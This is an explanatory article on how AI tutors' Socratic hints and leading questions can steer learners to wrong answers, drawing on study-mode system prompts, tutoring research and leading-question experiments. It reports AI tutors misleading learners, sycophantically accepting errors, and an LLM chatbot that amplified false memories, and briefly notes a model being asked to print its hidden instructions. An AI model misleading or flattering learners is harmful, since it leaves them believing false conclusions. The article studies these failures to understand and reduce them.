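# Misleading scaffolding by AI tutors: how guided questions can steer learners toward wrong answers

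## How an AI tutor's questions can lead a learner to a wrong answer

An AI tutor is a program instructed to teach rather than only to answer. It is built on a large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text and replies in ordinary language. Many AI tutors withhold the answer and offer hints and questions instead, on the theory that people learn more from an answer they reach themselves. This can work well, but if the tutor is wrong about the problem or about what the learner has done so far, its hints and questions can lead the learner to a false conclusion, as in this invented exchange.

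An AI tutor asks where a price ends up if a shop raises it by 20% and later cuts it by 20%. The learner correctly answers that it ends up 4% lower. The tutor replies, "Let's look at that again. What happens when two equal changes go in opposite directions?" The learner supposes that they undo each other. The tutor then asks, "So do the rise and the fall cancel?" and the learner changes the answer to "no change."

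The learner's first answer was right. A 20% rise takes a price of 100 to 120, and a 20% cut then takes off 24, leaving 96. In general, a rise and then a fall by the same fraction p multiplies the price by (1 + p)(1 − p) = 1 − p², which is always less than 1. The tutor never stated that the price returns to where it began, but the learner drew that conclusion from its two questions. The first question's use of "equal" carries a presupposition, something taken for granted without being stated. It presupposes that the two changes are equal in money, when they are equal only as percentages. "Do the rise and the fall cancel?" is also a leading question, meaning one whose wording suggests its own answer.

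In education, scaffolding is temporary help that lets a learner do a step they could not yet do alone. Socratic tutoring is teaching through questions and hints while withholding the answer. Misleading scaffolding is any hint or question that moves a learner toward a wrong conclusion, or keeps them in one, whether or not anyone intends it. This is narrower than an AI tutor getting a fact wrong. Learners often miss errors in a tutor's plain statements too, but a suspicious learner can at least check a claim the tutor has stated. In the price dialogue, the false claim appears only once, in the learner's own words.

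### The hidden instruction

An AI tutor usually withholds answers because of instructions the learner never sees. The developer writes these instructions, often called a system prompt, and the program sends them to the model along with whatever the learner types. Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) published their instructions in *Turning Errors into Successes*. In their online experiment, adults wrote equations for problems about fences, and some of them entered a chat with an LLM tutor after each attempt. In one problem, a dog daycare had 500 feet of fencing and a 10-foot gate that needed no fencing. The researchers gave the tutor the problem, the correct equation (2x + 2y − 10 = 500) and a written explanation, then told it to withhold the answer and guide the participant "through a series of scaffolded questions".

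An answer key is a correct solution that the tutor has and the learner cannot see. Tutoring often happens without one. When a student pastes a homework problem into a chatbot, for example, the model has to find the answer itself before it can guide the student toward it.

ChatGPT's study mode launched on the same principle. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) describes custom instructions written with teachers and scientists, and a plan to train the behaviour into the models later. On launch day the programmer Willison (2025) asked the model to print those instructions and got the same text in several ways. They directed the model to use "questions, hints, and small steps so the user discovers the answer for themselves" and, in capitals, not to do the user's work. They also directed it to "always know the next step". This helps keep a lesson moving, but a model can also follow that instruction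 while leading the learner toward a wrong answer.

Northeastern University's *System Instructions for a Claude Learning Mode Project* (2025), a sample for a calculus course, goes further with the line "Use leading questions rather than direct answers". Taken literally, this calls for the kind of question that did the harm in the price dialogue, though it presumably means questions that lead somewhere useful. The sample also includes gentle nudges when students head in the wrong direction, which work only if the model can identify a wrong direction. It has no instruction for Claude to solve the problem before asking about it, although a current model may well do so unprompted.

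Other designers rule out leading questions. Al-Hossami and Bunescu (2025), in *Reasoning Trajectories for Socratic Debugging of Student Code*, had LLMs write conversations in which a teacher helps a student find a bug. Their prompt forbids the teacher to state an inference and ask the student to confirm it. In one example, the student has to work out that a piece of Python code, range(1), produced the value 0. The teacher should ask "Where did the value 0 come from?" and should not ask the student to agree that it came from range(1). The first question leaves the student something to work out, while a student could say yes to the second without following any of the reasoning. But an open question can still contain the mistake, as "What happens when two equal changes go in opposite directions?" does.

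### How the makers describe their study modes

Companies describe the main products in much the same way. According to OpenAI's current help page, *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, the mode takes "a Socratic-style approach" in which ChatGPT may ask what the user already knows, where they got stuck or what step they would try next, though it may sometimes give a direct answer. Study mode is available on every plan and with every ChatGPT model, so models of quite different ability can ask questions in the same style.

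Google's *Use learning tools in Gemini Apps* presents Guided Learning, a feature of Gemini, as a way to use Gemini as a tutor. The launch announcement, *Guided Learning in Gemini* (Heymans, 2025), promises "probing and open-ended questions" and problems broken down step by step. Heymans, Google's vice president for learning, also reports that better prompting alone did not produce a good learning tool. Google therefore trained a family of models, LearnLM, for teaching and built their abilities into Gemini. The questioning in Guided Learning therefore comes partly from training, not only from a hidden instruction.

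Anthropic's *Navigating AI in higher education together* compares Claude's learning mode to a good tutor that "asks questions that help you find the answers yourself". The sample questions in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude for Education* (2025) are very neutral: "How would you approach this problem?" and "What evidence supports your conclusion?" At first only university users had the mode. Engadget's *Anthropic brings Claude's learning mode to regular users and devs* reported its later release to everyone as a "Learning" style that users can switch off at any time.

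The main selling point of Khanmigo, a tutor from the education nonprofit Khan Academy, is that it withholds answers. Khan Academy's *Khanmigo is your always-available teaching assistant* contrasts it with ChatGPT by saying that it "guides learners to find the answer themselves", though this contrast is a little dated now that ChatGPT has a study mode. In *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, founder Sal Khan writes that the newer version prompts students to explain how they arrived at an answer, while the old one waited for them to ask for help. Those explanations should give the tutor more information to work with. All of these pages describe what the makers want their tutors to do and provide no evidence of how often the tutors succeed.

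### Four ways guidance goes wrong

A tutor that follows its instruction perfectly and never reveals an answer can still mislead a learner. The price problem shows how. The dialogue below is also invented.

The tutor may be steering the learner toward an answer that is itself wrong. Suppose the learner has not answered yet and the tutor mistakenly has "no change" in mind. It asks, "If the price goes up 20% and comes back down 20%, where is it now?" The words "comes back" suggest that the price returns to where it started. In *Khanmigo Math Computation and Tutoring Updates*, DiCerbo explained a few years ago how a tutor could have a wrong answer in mind. An LLM predicts the most probable next number, which isn't always the correct one. Khan Academy's remedies included a calculator and access to human-written solutions, and DiCerbo reports that Khanmigo's accuracy improved when it had those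 solutions first.

That explanation dates from the time of GPT-4o. Khan says models are "far better at math now", and a strong current model would be unlikely to miscalculate a 20% price cut. But a tutor can steer a learner toward a wrong answer even when its arithmetic is right. OpenAI advises users to upload a clearer version if ChatGPT misses something in an image or file, and a model that misreads a worksheet may correctly solve the wrong problem. Answer keys can also be wrong. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) had people compare tutor replies to students' mistakes, and its rating form let them skip a dialogue if they believed the "correct" solution on file was incorrect or misleading.

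In a false alarm, the tutor treats correct work as mistaken. The learner types only "96". The tutor has the right answer but misreads how the learner got there, and asks, "Did you remember to take the second 20% off the new price?" The learner already did, but the question sounds like a correction, so the learner takes off another 20% and arrives at 76.80. The tutor in the opening dialogue made both errors, because it had the wrong target and therefore treated a correct answer as a mistake.

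A tutor may mark a correct answer wrong if its answer key is too narrow. In a screening question for their experiment, Asher and colleagues asked about a rectangular enclosure beside a river, with 200 feet of fencing and none on the river side. Both x + 2y = 200 and 2x + y = 200 are right, depending on which side lies along the water. The experiment's scoring program accepted either, in any algebraically equivalent form. A tutor that had only one of these equations as its answer and compared responses too literally would have tried to correct half the people who got it right. For programming, *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) argues that compiling, running and testing the student's code should determine whether it works, and that the model should only discuss the result.

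Sometimes the tutor doesn't have the learner's work. In early 2024 the mathematics educator Dan Meyer gave Khanmigo an equation for a line with the right intercept but an inverted slope (3/2 instead of 2/3), then asked for help. In *Khanmigo Doesn't Love Kids*, he describes repeating this a dozen times and each time getting questions that started from scratch. One asked for the y-intercept, which he had already given correctly. He guessed that Khan Academy's software never passed the student's answer to the model. By April he noted that Khan Academy had changed how Khanmigo handles student thinking. This is a weak example of a tutor casting doubt on correct work, because Khanmigo never called the intercept wrong and no real learner was involved. Still, a student asked about something they have already answered could reasonably conclude that they got it wrong.

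The opposite failure is the missed error, where the tutor accepts or overlooks mistaken work. Suppose a learner says that a 20% increase and a 20% decrease leave a price unchanged because plus 20 and minus 20 make zero. The tutor replies, "Nice work! Would the same thing happen with 30%?" This question leads the learner to turn the mistake into a general rule and practice applying it. The rule is a misconception if it becomes a stable false belief that produces predictable mistakes.

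A missed error may come from inattention or from sycophancy, a model's tendency to put agreeing with or pleasing the user ahead of accuracy. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) includes sample student messages that pressure a tutor in this way. In one, the student says that their notes support the misconception and asks if the tutor is sure. In another, the student begs not to feel stupid. The accompanying tutor instruction reads, "Be kind and supportive, but don't validate incorrect claims", which is harder to follow when the student is pleading for agreement.

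A tutor can also mislead a learner with a hint that is true but ambiguous. Suppose a price of 100 rises by 20% and then falls by 20%, and the learner has reached 120 and is stuck. The tutor says, "Remember, the second 20% isn't the same amount of money as the first." The hint doesn't say which amount is larger, so a learner who guesses that the second is smaller will conclude that the final price is above 100. The tutor can catch this by reading the learner's reply carefully, but the reply may be too short to reveal the mistake. A "yes" or "ok" is consistent with either reading of the hint. Asher and colleagues point out that a tutor has to infer misconceptions from ambiguous input, and they cite a trial of Khanmigo in 18 middle schools where most student messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts.

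### Giving the answer away

Replying "It ends 4% lower, because 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96" is also bad Socratic tutoring, but the problem is that it gives away the answer. Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues (2026), in *SAFETUTORS*, a test of the ways AI tutors can harm learning, list disclosing too much and reinforcing misconceptions as separate risks. Their example of disclosing too much is a student who faces 3x + 5 = 20 and asks whether x is 2. A good tutor has the student substitute 2 and check. A bad one replies that x is 5 and writes out the derivation, a response that Hazra and colleagues call "correct, clear, and pedagogically harmful". That student still leaves with a true belief about x. The rating criteria in *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* also separate giving away the answer from misleading the student. One requirement is that a reply not reveal the final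 answer, and others are that it be factually correct, avoid misleading wording and not invent errors in a correct solution.

The distinction matters for evaluating tutors, because a tutor that never discloses anything can score perfectly on withholding while leading learners to a wrong answer. The two goals also conflict somewhat. According to Asher and colleagues, a hint has to be specific enough to move the student forward without giving the answer away. A tutor that withholds too much will tend to produce vague hints like the one about the second 20%. A more specific hint, such as "20% of 120 is 24", gives away a step, but the rating criteria allow this because sharing the result of a substep may sometimes be necessary.

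### Wrong steps that the dialogue repairs

Some wrong answers in a Socratic dialogue do no harm. In Benjamin Jowett's translation of Plato's *Meno*, Socrates draws a square with sides of two feet and an area of four square feet, then asks an enslaved boy in Meno's household for the side of a square with twice the area. The boy says the side must also be double, so four feet. Socrates tells Meno that the boy is only guessing that because the square is double, the line is double. Socrates' wording seems to have contributed to the error.

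Socrates then gets the boy to see that a square with four-foot sides contains four copies of the original, so its area is sixteen square feet, not eight. The boy agrees that the side he wants must be longer than two feet and shorter than four. This is true (the length is 2√2, about 2.83), but the boy misreads the hint and answers three. Socrates asks what three times three is, and the boy says nine, which corrects the second mistake too. "Indeed, Socrates, I do not know," says the boy. Socrates argues that he is better off for knowing that he doesn't know, because before, he would have been "ready to tell all the world again and again" that a double square has a double side.

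Socrates then adds three more squares to the original, draws a diagonal across each of the four, and leads the boy to the answer that the side of the eight-square-foot square is the diagonal of the four-square-foot one. The boy does little here except agree. His agreement proves nothing, because a few minutes earlier he had agreed just as readily that a square with four-foot sides has an area of eight square feet. The result is trustworthy because the areas can be counted. Each diagonal cuts a four-square-foot square in half, and four of those halves make eight square feet. If Socrates had stopped after the boy's first answer, or praised it, the dialogue would have been misleading scaffolding.

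Al-Hossami and Bunescu deliberately build in this kind of detour. In one of their examples, a student has to write a function that returns the square of the average of two numbers. The student writes x + y / 2, believing that Python adds before it divides. For 1 and 3, the function should return 4, but it returns 6.25. The instructor asks what x + y / 2 equals, the student says 2, and the instructor does not correct this. The instructor then asks what the function returned and what number was squared to get that result. That number is 2.5, not 2, and the student works out that Python divided first. Anyone who read only the first few messages would wrongly record that the instructor missed the error.

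Judging whether guidance was misleading requires reading the whole dialogue to see if it ever tests the mistake against something that contradicts it, such as a count of squares or the output of a program. In the price dialogue, asking for 20% of 120 would have been enough to expose the mistake, but a tutor that already treats "no change" as the right answer has no reason to ask.

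## Why learners follow a misleading question: the theory

The learner in the price dialogue could have worked out 20% of 120 without the tutor's help, and must have done something similar to get 4%. Four ideas help explain why such a learner might still drop a right answer. They come from the philosophy of language, the psychology of teaching, memory research and studies of mathematics classrooms, and all predate today's AI tutors. Most of the evidence for them concerns questions from people who knew the right answer, so applying them to an AI tutor that has the wrong one is partly guesswork.

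### What a question takes for granted

It is hard to answer "What happens when two equal changes go in opposite directions?" without accepting that the changes are equal. *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, by the philosopher David Lewis (1979), explains why people usually accept such presuppositions. Lewis pointed out that it is surprisingly difficult to say something that fails because a presupposition is missing. Someone who hears "All Fred's children are asleep" without knowing that Fred has children will normally just accept that he does. Lewis called this the rule of accommodation. If a remark needs a presupposition to be acceptable and the conversation doesn't contain it yet, then within certain limits, making the remark adds that presupposition to the conversation.

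Lewis contrasted this with keeping score in baseball, where a batter who walks to first base after three balls has broken the rules, because walking there doesn't turn three balls into four. In a conversation, acting as if something were already settled often does settle it. Stalnaker (2002) uses the term "common ground" for the background information that people in a conversation presume they share. After the tutor's first question, the common ground includes the assumption that there are two equal changes.

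The rule applies only if nobody objects. Lewis's sample objections are "But France has three kings!" and "Whadda ya mean, 'even George'?" To object, the learner would have had to notice the false presupposition and correct the tutor by writing something like "What do you mean, equal?"

Accommodation doesn't fully explain why learners follow a misleading question. Lewis allows that people sometimes take something for granted only "for the sake of the argument", so a learner could go along with "equal" in the chat and still not believe it. *Philosophy of Language*, a set of MIT course notes on Lewis's paper, also raises the question of whether accommodation only fills gaps or can make people reject what they already believed. The learner already believed that the price ends up 4% lower, but they may never have thought about whether the two changes were the same size. In that case, the question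 did fill a gap. If so, a presupposition should do the most damage to learners who have the correct answer but don't quite know why it is correct.

### Why the tutor is asking

The learner can also take the tutor's question as a sign that the answer was wrong, since a helpful tutor would have little reason to say "Let's look at that again" if "4% lower" were right.

Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, turned this kind of inference into a mathematical model. Their teacher knows the correct idea, h, and picks an example, d, to help the learner find it. Their learner knows that the teacher is trying to help. Two equations describe them:

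P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) = P_teacher(d | h) P(h) / Σ P_teacher(d | h′) P(h′)

In the first equation, the teacher favours examples that would make the learner believe the correct idea, and α sets how strongly. When α is zero, the teacher picks at random among the examples that fit the idea. Shafto and colleagues set α to one. The second equation is Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a belief on evidence. The learner starts with a prior belief in each idea, P(h), and weights it by how likely a helpful teacher would be to choose this example if that idea were correct. The sum covers all the ideas under consideration. Each equation depends on the other, and one way to solve them is to alternate between them until the numbers stop changing.

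Seventy-three undergraduates played a game that tested the model. In the game, a teacher sees a rectangle on a board and marks points to help a learner guess where it is. With two points inside the rectangle, the model predicts that the teacher will put them in opposite corners and the learner will draw a rectangle tightly around them. People did roughly that. After an adjustment for area, 87% of the inside points that teachers chose were in corners. Learners who believed a teacher had chosen the points tended to draw rectangles with the points in the corners, while learners who had picked the points themselves did not.

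This way of learning works well with a good teacher but badly if the teacher isn't what the learner thinks. Suppose the two points had landed at random inside the rectangle. Along each side, they would be on average a third of the side's length apart, so a rectangle drawn tightly around them would on average have only a ninth of the true area. The error would come from the learner's false assumption about where the points came from, not from worse reasoning.

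Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2020), in *Children Change Their Answers in Response to Neutral Follow-Up Questions*, extended the idea from examples, as in the rectangle game, to questions such as "Is that your final guess?" They argue that such a question carries information if the asker knows the answer and would rather say "correct" than "incorrect". Such an asker confirms right answers directly and tends to question wrong ones, so the question suggests a mistake. It would carry no information if the asker were equally ready to say both, and would suggest that the answer was right if the asker were quicker to say "incorrect".

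### How much one question can change

Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. A learner is 70% sure of an answer and believes that the tutor asks "Are you sure?" after 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. Out of 100 such answers, 70 are right and 30 are wrong. The learner expects the tutor to question 7 of the right ones and 24 of the wrong ones. Only 7 of those 31 are right, so one question should cut the learner's confidence from 70% to about 23%:

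0.7 × 0.1 / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.07 / 0.31 ≈ 0.23

Now suppose the tutor actually questions 60% of right answers, perhaps because it was instructed to keep asking questions. It then questions 42 right answers and 24 wrong ones, so the learner's confidence should fall only to 42/66, or about 64%. But the learner doesn't know how often the tutor questions right answers, so their confidence still falls to 23%.

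| Per 100 answers, 70 of them right | Tutor as the learner imagines it | Tutor as it really is |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that the tutor questions | 7 | 42 |
| Wrong answers that the tutor questions | 24 | 24 |
| Chance that a questioned answer is right | 23% | 64% |
| Right answers if the learner switches every time | 87 | 52 |

The last row applies to questions with only two possible answers, so switching from a wrong answer always gives the right one. Switching would raise the score from 70 to 87 if the tutor behaved as the learner imagines, but with the real tutor it lowers the score to 52. This can happen even if the learner isn't gullible and the tutor says nothing false.

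Fairly confident learners are vulnerable too. With the rates the learner imagines, a questioned answer is still more likely right than wrong only if the learner was at least 89% sure beforehand. If the learner treats a second "Are you sure?" as fresh evidence, confidence falls further, from 23% to under 4%. Treating it that way would be a mistake if the tutor asks both times for the same reason, such as relying on the same wrong answer.

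Learners also take the lack of a question as evidence that their answer is right. If the tutor moves on without asking one, the learner's confidence in that answer should rise from 70% to about 91%. A tutor that misses an error can therefore do harm even without praising the answer.

To see whether people's real expectations are anything like this, Bonawitz and colleagues looked at transcripts of mothers talking at home with children aged two to six. The mothers followed 8% of right answers and 35% of wrong answers with a neutral question, usually a repeat of the original one. At those rates, someone who starts out 70% sure of an answer should be only about a third sure after one neutral question. The sample is small, since the researchers could verify only 84 answers, 20 of them wrong.

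The researchers then ran four experiments with four- and five-year-olds. In most of them, a child guessed which of two cups hid a sticker, and the experimenter asked, "Is that your final guess; which cup do you think has the sticker inside?" Some children had heard the experimenter say that she would look inside the cups first, and others had heard her say that she wouldn't. Across all four experiments, 62 of 112 children changed their guess when the experimenter knew the answer, compared with 31 of 112 when she didn't. Among children whose experimenter knew the answer, the older half were somewhat more likely to switch than the younger half, which makes simple confusion an unlikely explanation.

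That supports the theory, but the evidence comes from preschoolers guessing about stickers, and it concerns neutral questions from a person rather than misleading ones from a program. An adult who uses an AI tutor might learn over time that it questions nearly everything and stop reading much into its questions. Bonawitz and colleagues suggest that teachers say openly when a question is meant to be neutral. An AI tutor might only need to tell learners that it questions right and wrong answers alike, provided that this is true.

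### Remembering one's own answer

When the tutor asks "So do the rise and the fall cancel?", the learner changes the answer to "no change". The learner may remember those words better than if the tutor had written them.

Slamecka and Graf (1978), in *The Generation Effect*, gave students cards with one word, the first letter of another, and a rule linking the two. Given the rule "synonym", the word "rapid" and the letter "f", a student would say "fast". For comparison, students read both words aloud. In all five experiments, people remembered words better when they had produced them. In a recognition test with rhyming words, producing a word improved memory for that word but not for the word that prompted it. If tutoring works the same way, the learner would remember their answer, "no change", better without remembering the tutor's question any better.

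The benefit may also last. *Generation and the subjective feeling of "aha!" are independently related to learning* cites a meta-analysis that found a larger advantage after longer delays. The paper also links the "aha!" feeling to later memory, independently of whether the learner produced the solution. A false conclusion that feels like a discovery could conceivably be remembered better for both reasons.

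We can't tell from the classic experiments whether any of this holds for wrong answers. Slamecka and Graf's students made few mistakes, with median error rates of 6% in the first experiment and 7% in the second, and the researchers left those items out of the scoring.

*Investigating a mental effort explanation of the generation effect using pupillometry* provides slightly more relevant evidence. Its participants produced the intended word 77% of the time. When the analysis included the unintended words, participants remembered 60% of the words they had produced and 51% of those they had read, so the advantage doesn't depend on excluding them. But most of the words produced were the intended ones, and remembering an unintended word in a memory test is very different from holding a false belief about percentages.

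Some evidence suggests that producing answers protects people against false memories. *Reducing False Recognition in the Deese-Roediger/McDermott Paradigm* reports an experiment that compared people who generated words with people who read them. The generators falsely recognised 32% of related words that had never appeared, and the readers 43%. But in eyewitness research, pressing people to describe an object they never saw makes them more likely to remember seeing it.

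*Can we learn from errors?* cites several kinds of experiment in which people gave a wrong answer, received the right one and updated what they knew. A tutor guiding learners toward a wrong answer never gives that correction, so it is reasonable to worry that a wrong answer they produce themselves will stick. But these experiments don't establish that a learner who reasons their way to "no change" remembers it better than one who reads it.

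### Questions that leave only one answer

The two questions in the price dialogue also work as a sequence, a pattern mathematics educators call funnelling. *Dialogue in mathematics classrooms* cites Bauersfeld's 1980 work for the idea that teachers funnel learners' responses toward the answers they want. Wood later contrasted funnelling with "focusing", in which the teacher's questions follow the learner's thinking.

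*Questioning Our Patterns of Questioning* (Herbel-Eisenmann and Breyfogle, 2005) gives an example from an eighth-grade class. The teacher names two points on a line, (0, 0) and (4, 1), and asks for the slope. Nobody answers. The teacher asks for the rise, mentioning that it goes from 0 up to 1, then asks for the run, mentioning that it goes from 0 to 4. Finally the teacher says "So the slope is" and waits, and the students and teacher say "0.25" together.

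The answer is correct, but the students may not know what a slope is. They subtracted zero from two numbers and finished a sentence. According to Wood, a student in this position only needs to respond to "surface linguistic patterns". If the teacher had mistakenly put the run over the rise, the same students could have finished the sentence with "4" just as easily.

The French mathematics educator Guy Brousseau called an extreme form of this the Topaze effect, after a play by Marcel Pagnol. In the play, a schoolmaster dictating to a weak pupil wants him to write the plural "moutons" (sheep), in which the final s is silent. He pronounces the s more and more heavily until the pupil can hear it. The pupil can then write the word correctly without knowing anything about plurals, so the dictation no longer tests the grammar it was meant to teach.

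In the price dialogue, "What happens when two equal changes go in opposite directions?" allows many replies, including a good one that asks in what sense the changes are equal. "So do the rise and the fall cancel?" allows only yes or no, and "so" makes yes sound like the natural conclusion. The learner gives the final answer but adds very little to the tutor's reasoning.

The narrowing may itself make learners doubt their answers. Nathan and Kim (2009) studied one teacher's questions over four days of algebra lessons. The teacher tended to ask a less demanding question after an inaccurate or incomplete answer, and usually a harder one after an accurate answer. A student who is used to this pattern could take an easier question as a sign that their last answer was wrong. A mistaken tutor could then start a loop in which it treats a right answer as an error and asks something easier, the learner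 becomes less sure, and the hesitant reply leads to an even easier question.

Funnelling can sometimes work as scaffolding. Herbel-Eisenmann and Breyfogle consider the view that the slope questions were scaffolding because they model what a student should ask when finding the equation of a line. They accept this only if the teacher explains why these are the right questions and gradually stops asking them. A learner who knows why each question is asked can also more easily notice one that doesn't belong.

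### What the learner can no longer check

Suppose the tutor had simply said, "The price ends up where it started." The learner could try this on a price of 100, get 96 and conclude that the tutor was wrong. One example would be enough because the tutor made a definite claim.

The question "Do the rise and the fall cancel?" is neither true nor false, so the learner can't check it directly. They have to work out what answer the tutor's questions point to, treat that answer as the tutor's suggestion, and then try it on a price of 100. Most people would naturally test someone else's claim this way, but they have less reason to test a conclusion they believe they just worked out themselves.

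Withholding the answer also hides the tutor's track record. In the calculation above, the learner believed that the tutor questions 10% of right answers, when the real figure was 60%. Seeing the right answer after each exchange would soon correct that belief. A learner who gives up a right answer after a question, and never sees the solution, will probably count the exchange as one more mistake that the tutor caught.

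People don't always catch false statements either. In *Memory and truth* (Metcalfe and Eich, 2019), 29 students answered 64 general-knowledge questions. Whenever a student was right, the computer displayed a plausible wrong answer to memorise, without revealing that it was wrong. When later asked for the true answers, the students gave them for 60% of the questions they had originally got right, and were more likely to do so if they had been confident at first. In a second experiment, where participants learned immediately that the displayed answer was false, the figure was 85%. The results suggest that people can often judge a stated answer against what they know, but that a plain false statement can still do considerable damage. The study had no condition in which questions led people to the same wrong answers.

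Socratic tutoring takes away an easy check on the tutor, but learners can still check the answer. In a problem about prices, for example, they can try a price of 100, whatever the tutor asks. Such checks work well in arithmetic and programming but much less well in a subject such as history, where a learner may have no quick way to test a conclusion.

### The argument that questions protect learners

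Supporters of Socratic tutoring can reply that questions are the safer way for an unreliable tutor to teach, because answering them makes learners think and notice contradictions. A learner who has to explain each step may find the one that doesn't work, when they might have accepted the same wrong answer if they had only read it.

Herbel-Eisenmann and Breyfogle rewrite their slope lesson to show how this might go. The teacher asks what "slope" means, and the students recall measuring the steepness of two staircases. They work out that a step 12 inches high and 12 inches deep has a slope of 1. When they return to the line, Lana says that its slope is 4. Jennifer objects that a slope of 4 would be steeper than those stairs, and this line isn't. Lana agrees and drops her answer. The students correct the mistake themselves by comparing the line with something they already understand. But the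 dialogue was invented to illustrate good practice, and the teacher in it knows the right answer.

They also reproduce an exchange from a real class, which is more convincing. Students know that a line has a slope of 1.5 and passes through (5, 9.5), and they need its y-intercept. Becky suggests graphing y = 1.5x, which gives 7.5 when x is 5, and subtracting that from 9.5. The teacher doesn't follow and asks whether Becky really meant to enter 1.5x while knowing it was the wrong equation. The question could easily sound like a correction, but Becky says "Yeah", carries on and gets the right intercept, 2.

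Becky had a reason for each step, so the teacher's doubtful question didn't worry her. The teacher had also just admitted to being lost, so the exchange is a little like the sticker experiments in which the experimenter hadn't looked under the cups. The exchange fits both views. An AI tutor with an answer key rarely sounds lost, even when it has misread the learner's work.

The two views make different predictions. If learners mostly try to infer what the tutor thinks, the same question should sway them much more when it comes from a trusted tutor than from a classmate, and learners who are unsure should be especially likely to abandon right answers. Telling learners that the tutor questions everybody should reduce the effect. If questions mostly make people reason, it shouldn't matter much who asks them, and most changes should be from wrong answers to right ones. A series of questions pointing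 to a wrong answer should also do less harm than stating that answer outright, at least when learners can check it.

The sticker experiments favour the first view, but they could not have favoured the second, because a child can't work out which cup has the sticker and has only the experimenter's behaviour to go on. In the price problem, the learner can calculate the answer. A fairer test would use problems like that one and a tutor working from a wrong answer. The tutor would state the wrong answer to some learners and ask others only questions that lead to it. Both groups would take a test without the tutor a week later.

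## Experiments on leading questions outside tutoring

Psychologists have studied misleading questions for about fifty years, mostly with eyewitnesses and young children, and some researchers now have chatbots ask such questions. None of the experiments below compares a mistaken tutor's questions with the same tutor's mistaken statements, so they can't show whether questioning protects learners from a tutor's errors or makes them more vulnerable. They show how much a question can sway people, and under what conditions.

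### One verb and some broken glass

In 1974, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students films of car crashes and asked how fast the cars had been going, changing only the verb in the question. SimpleStudy's *Loftus & Palmer (1974) Effect of Leading Questions (Edexcel A-Level Psychology)* reports a sample of 45 students, or about nine for each of five verbs. According to the study notes *Loftus and Palmer Reconstructive Memory*, students who read that the cars "smashed" into each other guessed about 41 miles per hour on average, compared with about 34 for "hit" and 32 for "contacted".

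Speed is hard to judge from a film, so the students may have taken the verb as a hint about what number to give, without remembering the crash any differently. A second experiment, with 150 students, tested whether the verb changed memory. One group was asked the speed question with "smashed", another with "hit", and a third wasn't asked about speed. A week later, without seeing the film again, all the students were asked whether they had seen any broken glass, though the film showed none. According to Themantic Education's *Key Study*, 16 of 50 students in the "smashed" group said yes, compared with 7 of 50 in the "hit" group and 6 of 50 in the group with no speed question.

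So almost all the harm came from the word "smashed" rather than from being asked about speed. The speed question didn't mention glass. The students who reported glass seem to have accepted that the crash was a smash and then added broken glass because it usually goes with one. The learner in the price dialogue does much the same, accepting the presupposition that the changes are "equal" and then wrongly concluding that they cancel. Still, two-thirds of the "smashed" group correctly said that they had seen no glass.

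### Asking a child again

The sticker experiments described earlier grew out of *Is that your final answer?* (Gonzalez, Shafto and colleagues, 2012), a smaller study with 32 preschoolers. In two practice rounds, the experimenter told each child once that the guess was right and once that it was wrong, whether or not this was true. In three further rounds, she only asked whether the child's guess was final. Children switched cups in 58% of these rounds if she had looked under the cups beforehand, and in 33% if she hadn't.

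This evidence is weaker than it seems because the significance test treated the 96 rounds as independent, although each child played three of them. Bonawitz and colleagues also reused some of the data in their 2020 paper, so the two papers aren't separate confirmations.

The practice rounds may be the part most relevant to tutors. The children had heard the experimenter say "right" and "wrong", so hearing neither could mean something to them. In the three earlier experiments, 48 of 76 children switched with a knowledgeable experimenter and 26 of 76 with an ignorant one. When Bonawitz and colleagues dropped the practice rounds from their last experiment, the figures fell to 14 of 36 and 5 of 36. One explanation they offer is that a child with no practice can't tell whether the adult is hinting at a mistake or didn't hear. The second possibility doesn't arise in a text chat with a tutor.

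The effect may be smaller in an adult who has already worked out an answer. Gonzalez and colleagues cite older work in which four-year-olds changed their answers to repeated yes-or-no questions more often than adults did.

 

### What a teacher leaves out

Teaching also affects which possibilities a learner considers. In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy* (2011), Bonawitz and colleagues gave preschoolers a new toy that could do several things. According to MIT News, the researchers introduced the toy in four different ways, and in one of them an adult expressly taught the child one of its functions. Those children played with the toy for less time than the other three groups and discovered fewer of its other functions. They probably trusted the teacher and assumed that a helpful adult who knew the toy would have shown them anything else interesting it did.

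A learner could reason the same way about a tutor's questions. If the tutor asks only about the direction of the two price changes, the learner may assume that their size doesn't matter. The questions would then be misleading together because of what they omit, even if each one is reasonable.

More recent work suggests that teaching doesn't always restrict exploration. Zsoldos and Király (2025), in *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, compared preschoolers who saw a toy demonstrated with others who got similar signals that they were being taught but had to find out for themselves what the toy did. Without a demonstration, the teaching signals didn't restrict the children's exploration. This is mildly encouraging for Socratic tutoring, at least for open questions such as "How would you approach this problem?" A question that walks the learner through one particular step is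 closer to a demonstration. Neither this study nor the earlier one involved a teacher who was wrong, and children who missed a toy's second function didn't come to believe anything false about the first.

### Chatbots that question witnesses

Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), including Loftus, extended the eyewitness research to chatbots in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*. They showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery. One group went straight to a memory test. The other three first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. One of these groups used an online form, one a scripted chatbot and one an LLM chatbot. One misleading question asked about a security camera in front of "the store where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot.

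| How people answered the questions | False memories right away | False memories a week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions before the test | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Online form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| LLM chatbot that confirmed their answers | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The percentages are shares of the five misleading points. The paper sometimes describes the 36.4% as a share of users, but it is the average for people in that group, who had 1.82 false memories out of five.

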